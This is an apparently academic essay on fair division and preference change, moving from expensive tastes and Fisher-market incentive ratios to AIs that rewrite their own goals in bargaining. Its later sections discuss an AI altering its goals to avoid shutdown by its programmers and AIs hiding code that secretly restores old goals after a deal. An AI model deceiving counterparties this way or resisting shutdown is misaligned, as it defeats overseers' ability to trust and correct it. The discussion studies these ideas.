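Arneson reaches a similar view from a different principle, that people should have equal opportunities for welfare, so that if they all chose equally prudently, they could all expect to be equally well off. Someone who then gambles and loses, or voluntarily cultivates an expensive preference, has no claim to more, but someone whose expensive preference comes from an upbringing they didn't choose does, up to the point where they could reasonably have adapted.

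He also denies that people give up this claim by standing behind their preferences. In his example, two poor tribes receive the same subsidy and hold similar rituals, one using peyote and the other a cactus drink. If the price of peyote rises sharply, the first tribe can fairly ask for more money and still be fully committed to its ritual.

| | A taste adopted to get more | A taste nobody could help having |
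|---|---|---|
| Equality of welfare | More resources | More resources |
| Rawls | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| Scanlon | Depends on how urgent the interest is | Depends on how urgent the interest is |
| Dworkin | Nothing extra | Nothing extra, unless it is an unwanted craving |
| Cohen | Nothing extra | Compensation, or help to unlearn it |
| Arneson | Nothing extra | Compensation, as far as the person can't adapt |

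Cohen and Arneson disagree about Jude, another character of Dworkin's. Jude is content with very little until he reads Hemingway and cultivates a desire to watch bullfights. He then needs more money than before, though still less than most people need to be equally well off. On Cohen's reading, Arneson has to keep Jude poor because Jude could have kept his original tastes. Cohen sees no injustice in giving Jude enough to travel to Spain, although he would deduct something from the usual income because Jude gets so much welfare from so little. If a society equalizes welfare, contented people like Jude get the smallest shares, so they have a strong reason to acquire an ordinary person's tastes.

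Cohen later came to think that some avoidable tastes deserve compensation because they rest on a judgment about what is valuable (Knight 2009). A man who believes that a certain kind of music is the best can't give it up without going against his own judgment. On this view, Louis might deserve compensation if he took up claret because he was convinced of its merits, but not if he did it for the income, because he could have kept drinking beer without going against anything he believed.

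### Finding out where a taste came from

On Cohen's and Arneson's views, a taste adopted on purpose to get more does not entitle a person to a larger share, even if the person really has it. But to apply either view, a society has to know people's pasts as well as their values. Louis and a man who grew up eating plovers' eggs might enjoy the eggs equally, and a perfect test of their tastes would give the same result for both.

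Arneson concedes that governments would lack most of the facts they need, and that people wouldn't trust them to collect the rest. He suggests using equal resources as a rough substitute. Cohen notes that even measuring welfare would require intolerable surveillance, and imagines an official from the "Ministry of Equality" asking people whether they are unusually happy today. He accepts that his view may depend on whether people have free will, but he thinks choice comes in degrees, so the more someone knew when choosing a taste, the weaker their complaint about its cost.

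A person could still get more by lying about the past, or by acquiring a taste in a way that looks accidental. Parents could also get more for their children by raising them to have expensive tastes, which the children would not have chosen. Cohen thinks such a taste can deserve compensation, and mentions someone who prefers plovers' eggs because his family ate them when he was a child.

In a 1995 postscript, Arneson proposes comparing people's prospects at the start of adulthood and letting them bear the consequences of their later choices. A 30-year-old then can't get a larger share by acquiring a new taste. But parents have 18 years to shape a child's tastes before the comparison.

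### Equal clamshells

Dworkin avoided these questions about people's pasts by giving each person a budget that doesn't depend on what they want. In the second part of his essay, shipwrecked people land on an uninhabited island and want to divide it fairly. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which are worthless except as money, and an auctioneer keeps adjusting prices until everything is sold. The result has to be envy-free, a requirement Dworkin called the envy test.

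The auction passes this test because everyone had enough clamshells to buy anyone else's bundle. It also guarantees each of *n* people a proportional share. The goods together cost exactly as many clamshells as the islanders have in total, so each can afford 1/*n* of every good.

The islanders could have passed the envy test by taking identical bundles. But people have different aims, so identical bundles would suit many of them badly, according to course notes from Pomona College. In the auction, each islander can spend on what matters to them, and pays more for goods that others also want. Dworkin holds that a share should be measured by what other people give up by not having it.

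If Louis and Mary hold such an auction with 15 clamshells each, Louis can no longer get a larger budget by wanting expensive things. After he takes up claret, his welfare is 7.5 and Mary's is still 15, assuming that prices stay the same.

### How Ben can make his clamshells go further

Suppose Ann and Ben hold the auction for their estate with 50 clamshells each. If both keep their original values, each property sells for 50 clamshells, so Ann buys the orchard, worth 70 points to her, and Ben buys the lake, worth 50 to him. This is one of the divisions they could have reached by bargaining.

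Now suppose Ben comes to value the orchard at 69 and the lake at 31. This raises the orchard's price to 69 clamshells and lowers the lake's to 31. Ben buys the lake and spends his remaining 19 clamshells on 28% of the orchard. By his original values, the lake is worth 50 points and his part of the orchard is worth 13.8, for a total of 63.8, up from 50. Ann's 50 clamshells now buy only 72% of the orchard, which is worth 50.7 points to her.

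Both still have 50 clamshells, and neither envies the other. But Ben has lowered the price of what he mainly buys. At the original prices, his new bundle would have cost 63.8 clamshells.

If Ben puts *b* points on the orchard, for any *b* from 50 up to just below 70, his share is worth

100 − 2,500/*b*

points by his original values. The closer he gets to Ann's values, the more he gains, up to about 64 points. If he goes past her, to 75 and 25, he becomes the one who buys the orchard, at a price of 70. He gets five sevenths of it and no lake, worth only 35.7 points to him.

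Ann already gets the whole orchard, so she gains nothing by changing her values if Ben keeps his. Once Ben has changed his values to 69 and 31, she can't win anything back. But, as under Adjusted Winner, she can protect herself if she changes first and Ben sees it.

| By original values | Ben keeps 50 and 50 | Ben changes to 69 and 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps 70 and 30 | Ann 70, Ben 50 | Ann 50.7, Ben 63.8 |
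| Ann changes to 51 and 49 | Ann 70, Ben 50 | Ann 31.4, Ben 49.0 |

If Ann has visibly changed her values to 51 and 49, the most Ben can gain by moving his values toward hers is about one point. If he changes at the same time, or doesn't notice that she has, their values pass each other again, and both are worse off than if only Ben had changed.

### Why nobody can more than double their share

Economists call an auction like this a Fisher market. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) notes the long-known fact that buyers in such a market have reasons to hide their true values. Chen, Deng and Zhang introduced the incentive ratio to measure how much a buyer can gain this way. It is the largest factor by which one party can multiply its result, measured by its true values, by reporting different values while everyone else's reports stay the same. A truthful rule has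 an incentive ratio of 1. In the estate, Ben can multiply his result by almost 1.29.

With equal budgets, the market produces the same divisions as Nash's rule, so the limit Huang and colleagues reported for that rule applies here too. Nobody acting alone can more than double their result. Chen, Deng and colleagues proved this limit for linear values like Ann's and Ben's in *Incentive ratios of Fisher markets*.

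This is because Ben already buys the best bundle he can afford at the honest prices. To double his result, he would need a bundle that costs at least 100 clamshells at those prices.

Some of what he bought went up in price or stayed the same. He paid for that part out of his 50 clamshells, so it would have cost him at most 50 at the honest prices. In the estate, that part is his 28% of the orchard.

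The rest, which in the estate is the lake, has become cheaper. These goods are now an even better bargain for anyone else who used to buy them, so the others spend at least as much on them as before and get at least as much of them. Ben therefore can't get more of them than he bought when he was honest, which again cost him at most 50. At the old prices, his two kinds of purchases together would have cost at most 100 clamshells, twice his budget.

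Ben can come very close to doubling his result by changing his values. Suppose he has 99 cousins who care only about a very large orchard, and each of the 100 heirs has one clamshell. Ben likes the lake exactly as much as 1/99 of the orchard. If he is honest, he buys the lake with his clamshell, and each cousin buys 1/99 of the orchard. If he comes to care about almost nothing but the orchard, he gets the lake for almost nothing, because nobody else wants it, and the rest of his clamshell buys about 1/100 of the orchard. By his original values, he then has about 1.99 times as much as he would have had by being honest.

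The limit is lower for people with Cobb-Douglas preferences, who spend a fixed fraction of their budget on each good. Chen, Deng and colleagues put it at *e*^(1/*e*), or about 1.445. Suppose Ben's original preferences lead him to spend 37% of his clamshells on a small part of a large orchard and the rest on a lake that nobody else wants. If he comes to want almost nothing but the orchard, he gets about 2.7 times as much of it and still gets the lake. By his original preferences, the new bundle is 1.445 times as good as the old one.

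In a 2022 paper, Chen, Deng and colleagues extended the limit of 2 to all gross substitutes, which are goods that people buy no less of when another good gets more expensive. They found the same limit for goods that are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* proves the limit for cakes.

These limits depend on everyone having a fixed budget. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) studies markets where people can spend only what they get for the goods they bring. With Cobb-Douglas preferences, or preferences for goods in fixed proportions, there is no limit to what one person can gain, because he can make a rival's goods nearly worthless by losing interest in them, which leaves the rival with almost nothing to spend. On Dworkin's island, nobody can shrink another person's budget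 this way, because the number of clamshells each person has doesn't depend on what others want.

Several people can also change their values at once. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* cites a proof that in any resulting equilibrium, the geometric mean of everyone's results, judged by their true values, is at least half of what it would be if everyone were honest. Ann and Ben lose much less than half: the geometric mean of their honest results, 70 and 50, is 59.2, and it falls to 56.7 if Ben copies Ann as closely as he can.

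### When the market is large

Suppose a thousand estates like this one go into a single market, with a thousand Anns and a thousand Bens. Orchards and lakes again cost 50 clamshells each. If one Ben changes his values to 69 and 31, he buys an orchard instead of a lake and pushes the price of orchards up to 50.05. He gets 99.9% of an orchard, worth 49.95 points by his original values, so he loses a little. The most he could gain by any other change is about 0.006 points, compared with about 14 with only one estate.

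Azevedo and Budish generalized this in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019). They showed that under an envy-free rule, people can gain almost nothing by lying if the market is large enough and the others' reports are random draws in which every type can appear. In such a market, one person's report hardly affects prices, so someone who reports another type's values gets roughly what people of that type get. Because the rule is envy-free, he doesn't prefer that to what he would get by telling the truth. The equal-budget market is one of their examples.

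*Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) bounds the remaining envy and the gain from lying in a related problem, where people receive combinations of whole items. When the mix of reported preferences is close to a given baseline, both are at most a constant times the sum of the distance from that baseline and 1/*N*, where *N* grows with the size of the market.

Having many people in the market doesn't by itself keep the gain small. Ben nearly doubled his result among 99 cousins because he was the only buyer of the lake. Chen, Deng and Zhang likewise found that the incentive ratio doesn't depend on market size when people need goods in fixed proportions. *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* shows that the possible gain shrinks as a buyer's largest share of any good shrinks. For a group acting together, the gain is at most a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), where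 *s* is the group's largest share of any good. A group that never gets more than a tenth of any good can gain at most about 11%.

The thousand Bens together get all the lakes, so this limit doesn't restrain them. If they all change their values to 69 and 31, the price of a lake falls to 31 clamshells, and each Ben gets 63.8 points by his original values. But if they are only pretending, each would do better by reporting his true values at the last minute, because at those prices his 50 clamshells would buy 1.6 lakes, worth 80.6 points. Many probably would, and the price of lakes would recover. Bens who have really changed their values have no reason to switch, since at those prices they value lakes and orchards equally per clamshell, so a real change can hold the group together where pretending might not.

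How much a group can gain also depends on the procedure. When people take turns picking whole items, someone acting alone can at most double their result, as in the market. But Huang and colleagues find that taking turns can let every member of a group of nine get up to ten times as much, whereas in the market at least one member can't more than double their result.

### Paying for more protection

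*The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* describes a family of rules for estates like Ann and Ben's that fall between the market and a truthful rule. Each party gets a guaranteed part of its market result, and the rest may go to waste.

| Most a party can gain by lying | Part of its market result that each party is sure to get | Most that any non-random rule with this limit can guarantee |
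|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 100% | 100% |
| 1.41 times | 61% | 71% |
| Nothing | 37% | 50% |

With only two parties, some of this waste is avoidable. The same paper gives an envy-free rule for dividing a cake between two people under which neither can gain more than a third by lying.

Splitting every good equally protects the heirs completely, as long as they don't trade afterwards. Whether this is worth the waste depends on the size of the market.

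With one estate, Ann loses 20 points under equal division, and Ben loses the chance to gain 14. With a thousand estates in one market, every Ann still loses 20 points, but a Ben acting alone could have gained only 0.006 points.

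## An AI that rewrites its goals and may switch back

Halving every good gives up a lot if the heirs couldn't have changed their values anyway. But an AI system that could edit its own code might really change its values, show the edited code to the other side, and restore the old version later.

### Why an AI would usually keep its goals

An AI usually has no reason to change its goals, because it judges any change by its present goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an AI that loves books until an arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them, after which it works against everything it used to want. He expected almost any sufficiently powerful AI to guard its goals for this reason. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and considers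 wanting thumbtacks instead. It compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and the old goal nearly always produces more.

Omohundro listed three exceptions. An AI might have a goal about its own goals, or it might delete part of a goal to save storage space. He thought neither very likely. He credited the third, which is strategic, to Carl Shulman. An AI could add a taste for revenge to its goals, even revenge that leaves it worse off, and show the new goals to a possible attacker. It would be like the vengeful responder in the ultimatum game, except that it would have chosen its taste for revenge instead of inheriting it.

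Miller and colleagues expand on this exception. They name three conditions that would probably hold in most cases where an AI wants to change its goals:

1. It expects to do better by its old goals if it changes them.
2. It cares how others will treat it.
3. Others can see its goals, at least in part.

An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would fail the second condition and keep its goals.

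The first condition can be met when others respond to an agent's goals and not just its actions. In the paper's example, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot unless the scan shows different goals. Ann faced the same kind of test, which she passed by really coming to like the lake. If others responded only to actions, a paperclip lover could act like a thumbtack lover whenever that produced more paperclips, without changing its goals.

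### Insisting on $80

In another of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. One has changed its goals so that getting less than $80 would be terrible for it, so the other will probably settle for $20. If both have made this change, both get nothing. The table assumes that two unchanged AIs would split the money evenly.

| | Second AI unchanged | Second AI insists on $80 |
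|---|---|---|
| First AI unchanged | $50, $50 | $20, $80 |
| First AI insists on $80 | $80, $20 | $0, $0 |

This is the game of chicken that Ann and Ben played under Adjusted Winner. If each AI has to choose without seeing the other's choice, the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy is for each to insist on $80 with a probability of 60%. Each then gets $32 on average whether or not it insists, and in 36% of meetings both insist and get nothing.

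Being able to change one's goals can also do harm. An agent normally keeps its promises partly to protect its reputation. An AI that could break a promise and then rewrite itself to be trustworthy has less to lose by breaking one, so others would trust its reputation less. And if everyone knows it could make itself honest, its failure to do so looks suspicious.

Full honesty isn't always best either. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell which it is. If the AI is free to lie, nobody believes its claims, so the attackers raid. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will announce a strong castle whenever it has one, so attackers will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Suppose an untouched castle is worth 100, a raided one 90 and a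 destroyed one nothing. The AI that can lie gets 90, and the honest one averages 50.

### Would competition wear the goals away?

Miller and colleagues also claim that fierce competition would leave little of what each AI originally wanted. Suppose an AI gives a weight of *p* to goals meant to influence others, such as caring about its allies, and the remaining weight to things like paperclips. Someone choosing an ally would prefer an AI that gives loyalty a weight of 51% over one that gives it 50%. So each AI has a reason to set *p* slightly higher than its rivals do, and *p* approaches 1.

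They compare this to a story that one of them tells game theory students. Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's last food and offers to free from hunger the 70% of people who mutilate themselves the most. Nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves to just short of it.

The argument assumes that many AIs compete for resources they need to survive, that falling slightly behind is fatal, that all of them have the same technology, and that they don't coordinate. It also assumes that resources keep rising with *p*, which is doubtful for toughness. Toughness in the lamp market settled at $10 because each extra dollar made more deals fail. Miller and colleagues themselves describe a case where aggressive AIs do well against passive ones but ruin each other, so some of each survive.

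The claim also depends heavily on how well the AIs can see each other's motives. An AI that wanted only paperclips would still try to survive and would treat its allies well as long as this led to more paperclips. It would do as well as a truly loyal AI unless others could see that its loyalty was only a means. Inherited biases likewise spread only if others could see them.

However, if goals are easy to read, AIs can also agree not to change them and check that everyone complies. The paper concedes that visibility would make such an agreement more stable, although an AI might still cheat in a way that only one neighbour could see. If the AIs ended up sharing goals, they could also coordinate more easily, and one of the assumptions would fail.

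The claim became weaker between versions. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, the January 2020 draft, predicted that an AI in such an environment would abandon almost all of its original goals. The published version adds "under certain plausible conditions" and treats convergence on a single set of goals as only a possibility. It also notes that allies may adopt part of each other's goals. An AI that loves paperclips then gives up some of its interest in them only because another AI acquires some interest in them.

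Miller and colleagues think an AI's interest in paperclips would probably never reach zero, because the AI would accept only changes that increase the number of paperclips it expects. But the AI can't make paperclips if it is destroyed, so under this rule it would accept almost any change it needed to survive.

### Building the changes into the rule

In 2009, participants in an online discussion considered how AIs that can read each other's code should share the gains from cooperation. Such AIs can commit to almost any joint plan, because each can run a program that follows the plan only if the other's program does too, but they still have to choose which plan to follow.

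One participant suggested a rule like relative utilitarianism, except that it ignores inefficient plans when rescaling each AI's values. Suppose Ann and Ben have four plans to choose from.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's values | 100 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Ben's values | 0 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| Sum after rescaling | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Sum if Ann lowers plan A to 65 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 1.00 |

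The rule picks plan C, worth 30 to Ann. If she comes to care less about plan A, which she wasn't going to get anyway, plan B looks nearly as good as her favourite. The rule then picks plan B, which is worth 60 to her, while Ben drops from 90 to 50.

Other participants raised problems unrelated to changing values. Tiny changes in the available plans could swing the result from one party's best plan to its worst, and a party with a better option outside the deal had no reason to accept the deal. Another participant pointed out Ann's trick and wanted a rule that no player could beat by altering its values beforehand. This is what strategyproof means if the other players stay the same. The rule's inventor replied that bargaining is usually open to this kind of self-handicapping, and recommended Schelling's book.

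The participant who had pointed out the trick thought it was easy to fix. A new rule would take the values the players would want to adopt under the old rule, and apply the old rule to those. The players would no longer need to change their values, because the new rule would already include the change.

Economists call this idea the revelation principle. If parties reach a result by misreporting under one rule, another rule can reach the same result from honest reports by changing them in the way the parties would have. This works well for the $100 in cash, where each heir did best to appear risk-neutral whatever the other did. The new rule treats both as risk-neutral and gives each $50.

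The rule's inventor objected that a player's best change usually depends on the changes others make. For example, when the heirs have equal budgets of clamshells, the outcome is stable if Ben copies Ann's values, but it is also stable if Ann copies Ben's instead, so the designer has to choose between them.

Suppose the new rule, which is meant to make changing one's values pointless, always calculates what happens if Ben copies Ann. Ann gets five sevenths of the orchard, worth 50 points to her, and Ben gets the rest, worth 64.3 to him. Ben can't improve on this by changing his values. But if Ann actually changes hers to 51 for the orchard and 49 for the lake, the rule has Ben copy the new numbers. He then buys the lake and 2% of the orchard, and Ann gets the other 98%, worth 68.6 points by her original values, a gain of 18.6.

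The designer could also build Ann's best change into the rule. That would give her nearly the whole orchard, but then Ben would gain by coming to value the orchard at 69 and the lake at 31. Each repair lets the other heir gain instead. The repairs could end only with a rule under which neither heir gains by changing values, and by Schummer's theorem, such a rule is either wasteful or lets one heir dictate.

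The revelation principle does hold when each party knows its own values but only the probabilities of what the others want. The new rule can then use each party's values alone to work out the change that party would make. Honesty is each party's best choice on average, provided the others are honest. But AIs that read each other's code know more than these probabilities, so they don't meet this condition.

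The new rule may also lose what made the old one attractive. Suppose two AIs ran the two competing firms and could change their goals to value each sale at $6. A rule with these changes built in would pay them $72 each instead of $100. The participant who proposed the repair accepted that it might lose something, but argued that self-modifying AIs would never have got the old rule's results anyway. That is true only if they would all have changed their goals. Two AIs that could have agreed to leave their goals alone would lose $28 each.

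### A drug and a deterrent

An AI might change its goals only for as long as it needs to. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a person who does this in a story called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who need at least 15 minutes to arrive. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children one by one unless the man hands over the gold in his safe within five minutes.

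If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify the robber's car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he means it. So the man swallows a drug that makes him briefly but completely irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he begs for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

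Parfit uses the story to show that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The drug works even though its effect is temporary, because it lasts longer than the robber can wait. If the man had kept an antidote at hand, the robber could have forced him to take it. An AI with a known way of restoring its old goals could likewise be forced to use it.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because a bluff would probably leak. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and achieve nothing that would justify their deaths. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. But a rational and good leader can't form it, because such a leader knows in advance that there will be conclusive reasons not to retaliate. *Nuclear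 Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* describes the odd consequence that, in some situations, only a corrupt person can do the right thing.

*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) discusses the philosopher David Gauthier's attempt to avoid this problem by arguing that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to follow it. Mark Vorobej replied that the best policy before an attack is to retaliate, but the best policy after it is not to. An agent who can choose again will therefore choose differently, and the enemy knows this. MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to change its preferences so that it wants to retaliate if attacked. MacIntosh later applied the same idea to promises.

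This answers Vorobej only if the change lasts. Suppose an attack does 100 units of harm, retaliation adds 50, and a real intention to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack from 20% to 2%. The table measures harm by the nation's original values.

| The nation's change | Chance of attack | Harm if attacked | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Lasting | 2% | 150 | 3 |
| Reversible, and the enemy knows | 20% | 100 | 20 |
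| Reversible, and the enemy doesn't know | 2% | 100 | 2 |

A nation does best if it can secretly change its values back, so the enemy has good reason to suspect that it can. If the enemy finds out, the change doesn't deter an attack. A lasting change does, but the nation then has to retaliate in the 2% of cases where the attack still comes.

### What the other side is paying for

The dilemma is less severe when the parties only divide something and then part. An AI that insists on $80 has to keep this goal only until it has the money. It can then restore its old goals and spend the $80 on what it originally wanted. The other side gains nothing from knowing this unless it can delay the deal or reopen it later.

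The same is true of a test that checks only current values. If Ann could change her values for an afternoon, she would pass the test, gain the full 11 points and change back before the neighbour could talk her into a bad trade.

But often the other side makes concessions in return for future behaviour. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants paperclips and whose programmers are considering turning it off. It changes its goals to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, because a promise wouldn't convince them. Suppose it will eventually control 100 units of resources, and the programmers will leave it running only if they expect to get at least 40.

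If they are sure that the change will last, 40 units are enough, and 60 go to paperclips. If they think there is a 20% chance that the AI will change back and take everything, it has to offer them 50, because 80% of 50 is 40. At 50% it has to offer 80, and above 60% no offer is enough. The same is true for an AI whose change is permanent if they doubt that it will last.

### Hidden ways back

Miller and colleagues describe how an AI, before changing its goals, might hide a computer virus near its own code that will later restore the old ones. The reversal has to be involuntary, because by then the AI will no longer want it. The AI will also know that its earlier self had a reason to plant such a virus and perhaps to erase the memory of doing so. Miller and colleagues therefore expect AIs with new goals to spend resources searching themselves for anything that could restore the old ones. In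 their story, the AI considers destroying itself to avoid becoming a paperclip maximizer again.

People who changed themselves on purpose would have a similar problem with memory. Parfit imagines people who pay hypnotists to make them believe it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so is worse for them. The hypnotists also have to make them forget the visit, because nobody could go on believing this while remembering where the belief came from.

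An AI might instead want to keep some control over later changes. Suppose a paperclip lover and a thumbtack lover ally, and both come to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks from joining it would outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip lover has agreed to two changes, each an improvement by its goals at the time, and now hates paperclips.

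The AI could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept a later one that was bad for its original goal. But any such protection for its original values would make the thumbtack lover trust the change less, since the AI would keep a reason to undo their bargain.

The delegate has the same weakness when his employer can change his contract. Ann's delegate earned 12% of whatever he won, or $9 if the talks failed, so he would refuse less than $75. If Ben offers $50 and won't move, the talks will fail and Ann will owe the delegate $9. She can offer him $10 to accept instead of his 12%, which leaves her with $40 and makes them both better off. If Ben expects this, the contract gives him no reason to offer more. An AI that sends an edited copy of itself to the talks is in Ann's position as long as it can edit the copy again. If it edits itself and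 keeps no backup, nobody is left who would want to renegotiate.

### Programs that respond to each other

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an online essay with edits from June and July 2026, counts changes to an AI's values as one kind of commitment. In its model, two AIs first choose the programs that will bargain for them, and bargaining starts once each has verified the other's program. A program's demands can depend on its opponent. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the opponent would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

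The AIs can also make partial commitments early and settle the details later. An AI may refuse to look at the other's commitments for a while. If Bob expects Alice to see his high demand and give way, he has a reason to commit to it, but he loses that reason if she isn't looking. Bob can refuse to look too, however, and they may then lock in incompatible demands. Unlike much earlier work, the model doesn't assume that the AIs will reach an equilibrium.

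One technique on its list is to keep a demand separate from a part of the program that can renegotiate it under certain conditions. Suppose two AIs both insist on $80 of $100, but each will switch to an even split if the other also insists on $80 and has the same clause. They get $50 each instead of nothing. An opponent without the clause can't trigger the switch, so including it doesn't weaken the demand.

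A reader's comment on the essay suggests making clashes less destructive. Two AIs might each claim 51% and destroy anything the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half point of the other's share for every point by which their own falls short of 51%. Each would end up with 47%. The essay assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither AI has private information, so neither could secretly keep a way to switch back to its old goals.

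### Using earlier values

A division rule can guard against changed values by using the values each party held at an earlier date, such as the day Ann and Ben's parents died. Ann would then get five sixths of the orchard under Adjusted Winner, whether or not she had since come to like the lake. An AI may leave better evidence of its past values than a person does, for instance in saved copies of its code. If an AI sends a successor or a delegate, the other parties can bargain as if they faced the original AI.

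Under this defence, Ann could still gain by lying about what she used to want, so the rule needs records that she can't forge. She could also have changed her values before the date if she foresaw the division. A much earlier date makes that less likely, but her values may have changed a lot since then for innocent reasons.

People who have sincerely changed also lose out. Suppose Ann came to value the orchard at 51 and the lake at 49 for reasons unrelated to the inheritance. By her new values, her share would be worth 42.5 points and Ben's 57.5, so she would envy him. Arneson's convert from Buddhism to Hinduism would likewise get a share suited to a Buddhist.

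When there is no arbitrator, knowing an AI's earlier goals isn't enough. If it now insists on $80, it won't accept $50 just because it would have done so last year. Ben could accept unfair demands only some of the time. If he thinks $50 each is fair, he could accept a demand for $80 with a probability slightly below 62.5%, so that the AI gets slightly less than $50 on average. Its original goals then give it no reason to start insisting on $80.

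Once the AI has changed, though, Ben gets about $12.50 on average by following this policy and $20 by giving in. So he has to bind himself to the policy, and the AI has to see that he has done so before it rewrites its goals.

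## A claimant who learns to want what nobody else wants

An AI that rewrites its goals to insist on $80 takes money from its rival. A claimant could instead come to want something the rival doesn't care about, so that they no longer compete.

Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a different estate, with a lake and a forest. Each puts 80 of their 100 points on the lake and 20 on the forest. Since their values are identical, Adjusted Winner gives each of them 50 points. If Ann then comes to love the forest and puts 80 points on it and 20 on the lake, she gets the whole forest and Ben gets the whole lake.

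| | Before Ann changes | After, by the values they now hold | After, by their original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Ben | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 160 | 100 |

By their present values, both heirs are much better off. By their original values, the total is still 100, because any division adds up to 100 when both have identical points. The change has only moved 30 points from Ann to Ben. A smaller change would also lose her points, but fewer. If she moved only to 50 points each for the lake and the forest, she would get the forest and 23% of the lake, worth 38.5 points by her original values.

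### What could make it worthwhile

The loss shrinks if the forest serves Ann's old aim almost as well. Perhaps she wanted the lake for its quiet, and the forest is nearly as quiet, so that both heirs originally put 55 points on the lake and 45 on the forest. Moving to the forest then loses her only 5 points, since half of everything is worth 50 to her. But she can't come out ahead this way, because the less attractive property is always worth less than 50.

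Ben could pay her to change, but if he gains exactly what she loses, compensating her would leave him no better off. Suppose instead that a shared lake is worth only 30 points to each of them, because they get in each other's way. Sharing everything gives each heir 40. If Ann takes only the forest, she falls to 20 and Ben rises to 80, so he could pay her the equivalent of 30 points and leave both with 50.

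Ann could also sell Ben her half of the lake without changing her values. A change would be worth more to him than the sale alone only if he fears that she will want the lake back and trusts the change to last. If she does change, she should first spend the money on her original aims, since afterwards she will probably spend it on the forest.

A change of values might also prevent a damaging fight. Suppose the heirs would otherwise go to court, which would use up 35 of the 50 points each could expect. The table shows the results, measured by the heirs' original values.

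| | Ben keeps his values | Ben comes to love the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps her values | Ann 15, Ben 15 | Ann 80, Ben 20 |
| Ann comes to love the forest | Ann 20, Ben 80 | Ann 15, Ben 15 |

If only Ann changes, she gains 5 points and Ben gains 65. Each heir would therefore rather wait for the other to change. If both change at once, they end up in court over the forest.

Finally, Ann may have wanted all along to have values that the world can satisfy, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. That wish is one of her original values, so it counts towards her gain. If she gives it a weight of *w* and gives the rest to what she wanted from the estate, the change is worth

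80*w* + 20(1 − *w*)

to her. This is more than 50 only if *w* is above one half.

### When many people have the same idea

Ann loses so much partly because there are only two heirs. Suppose ten heirs with her original values each get 10 clamshells to spend in an equal-budget market. The lake costs 80 clamshells and the forest 20, so each heir can buy an eighth of the lake or half the forest, either of which is worth 10 points.

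| Heirs who come to love the forest | Points for each of them, by new values | Points for each of them, by original values | Points for each heir who doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.5 | 40 |

Two heirs can change without losing anything by their original values, because together they have just enough to buy the forest at its old price. If more heirs come to want the forest, its price rises. When eight do, each is no more satisfied than before, even by the new values, and the two heirs who did not change get half the lake each. So anyone thinking of switching to an unclaimed good has to guess how many others will do the same.

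People can also compete less because they differ in how much they want. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses deals over resources in space between Bill, who cares about every extra unit almost equally, and Beth, who mainly wants to be sure of having enough. Bill can insure Beth against ending up with little, in return for a larger share when resources are plentiful. Forethought also favours a future with several value systems, partly because they could trade with each other.

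These deals use differences that people already have, but someone could also acquire such a difference on purpose. Suppose Ann and Ben share 10,000 units of resources and each value every unit equally, so each gets 5,000. Ann then changes her values so that each tenfold increase in her resources is worth the same to her, with 1 unit worth 0 points and 10,000 units worth 100. The rule that maximizes the sum of normalized values now gives her about 1,086 units. She has 76 points by her new values, and Ben has 89. By her original values, she has fallen from 50 points to 11.

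### Sour grapes

Ann may not have chosen to love the forest. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster built his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) around this story. Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster distinguished two ways in which people's wants come to fit what they can get. In adaptive preference formation, the wants shift without the person noticing. In character planning, the person knows what is out of reach and deliberately learns to want something else. Elster thought adaptive preference formation undermines autonomy and character planning doesn't.

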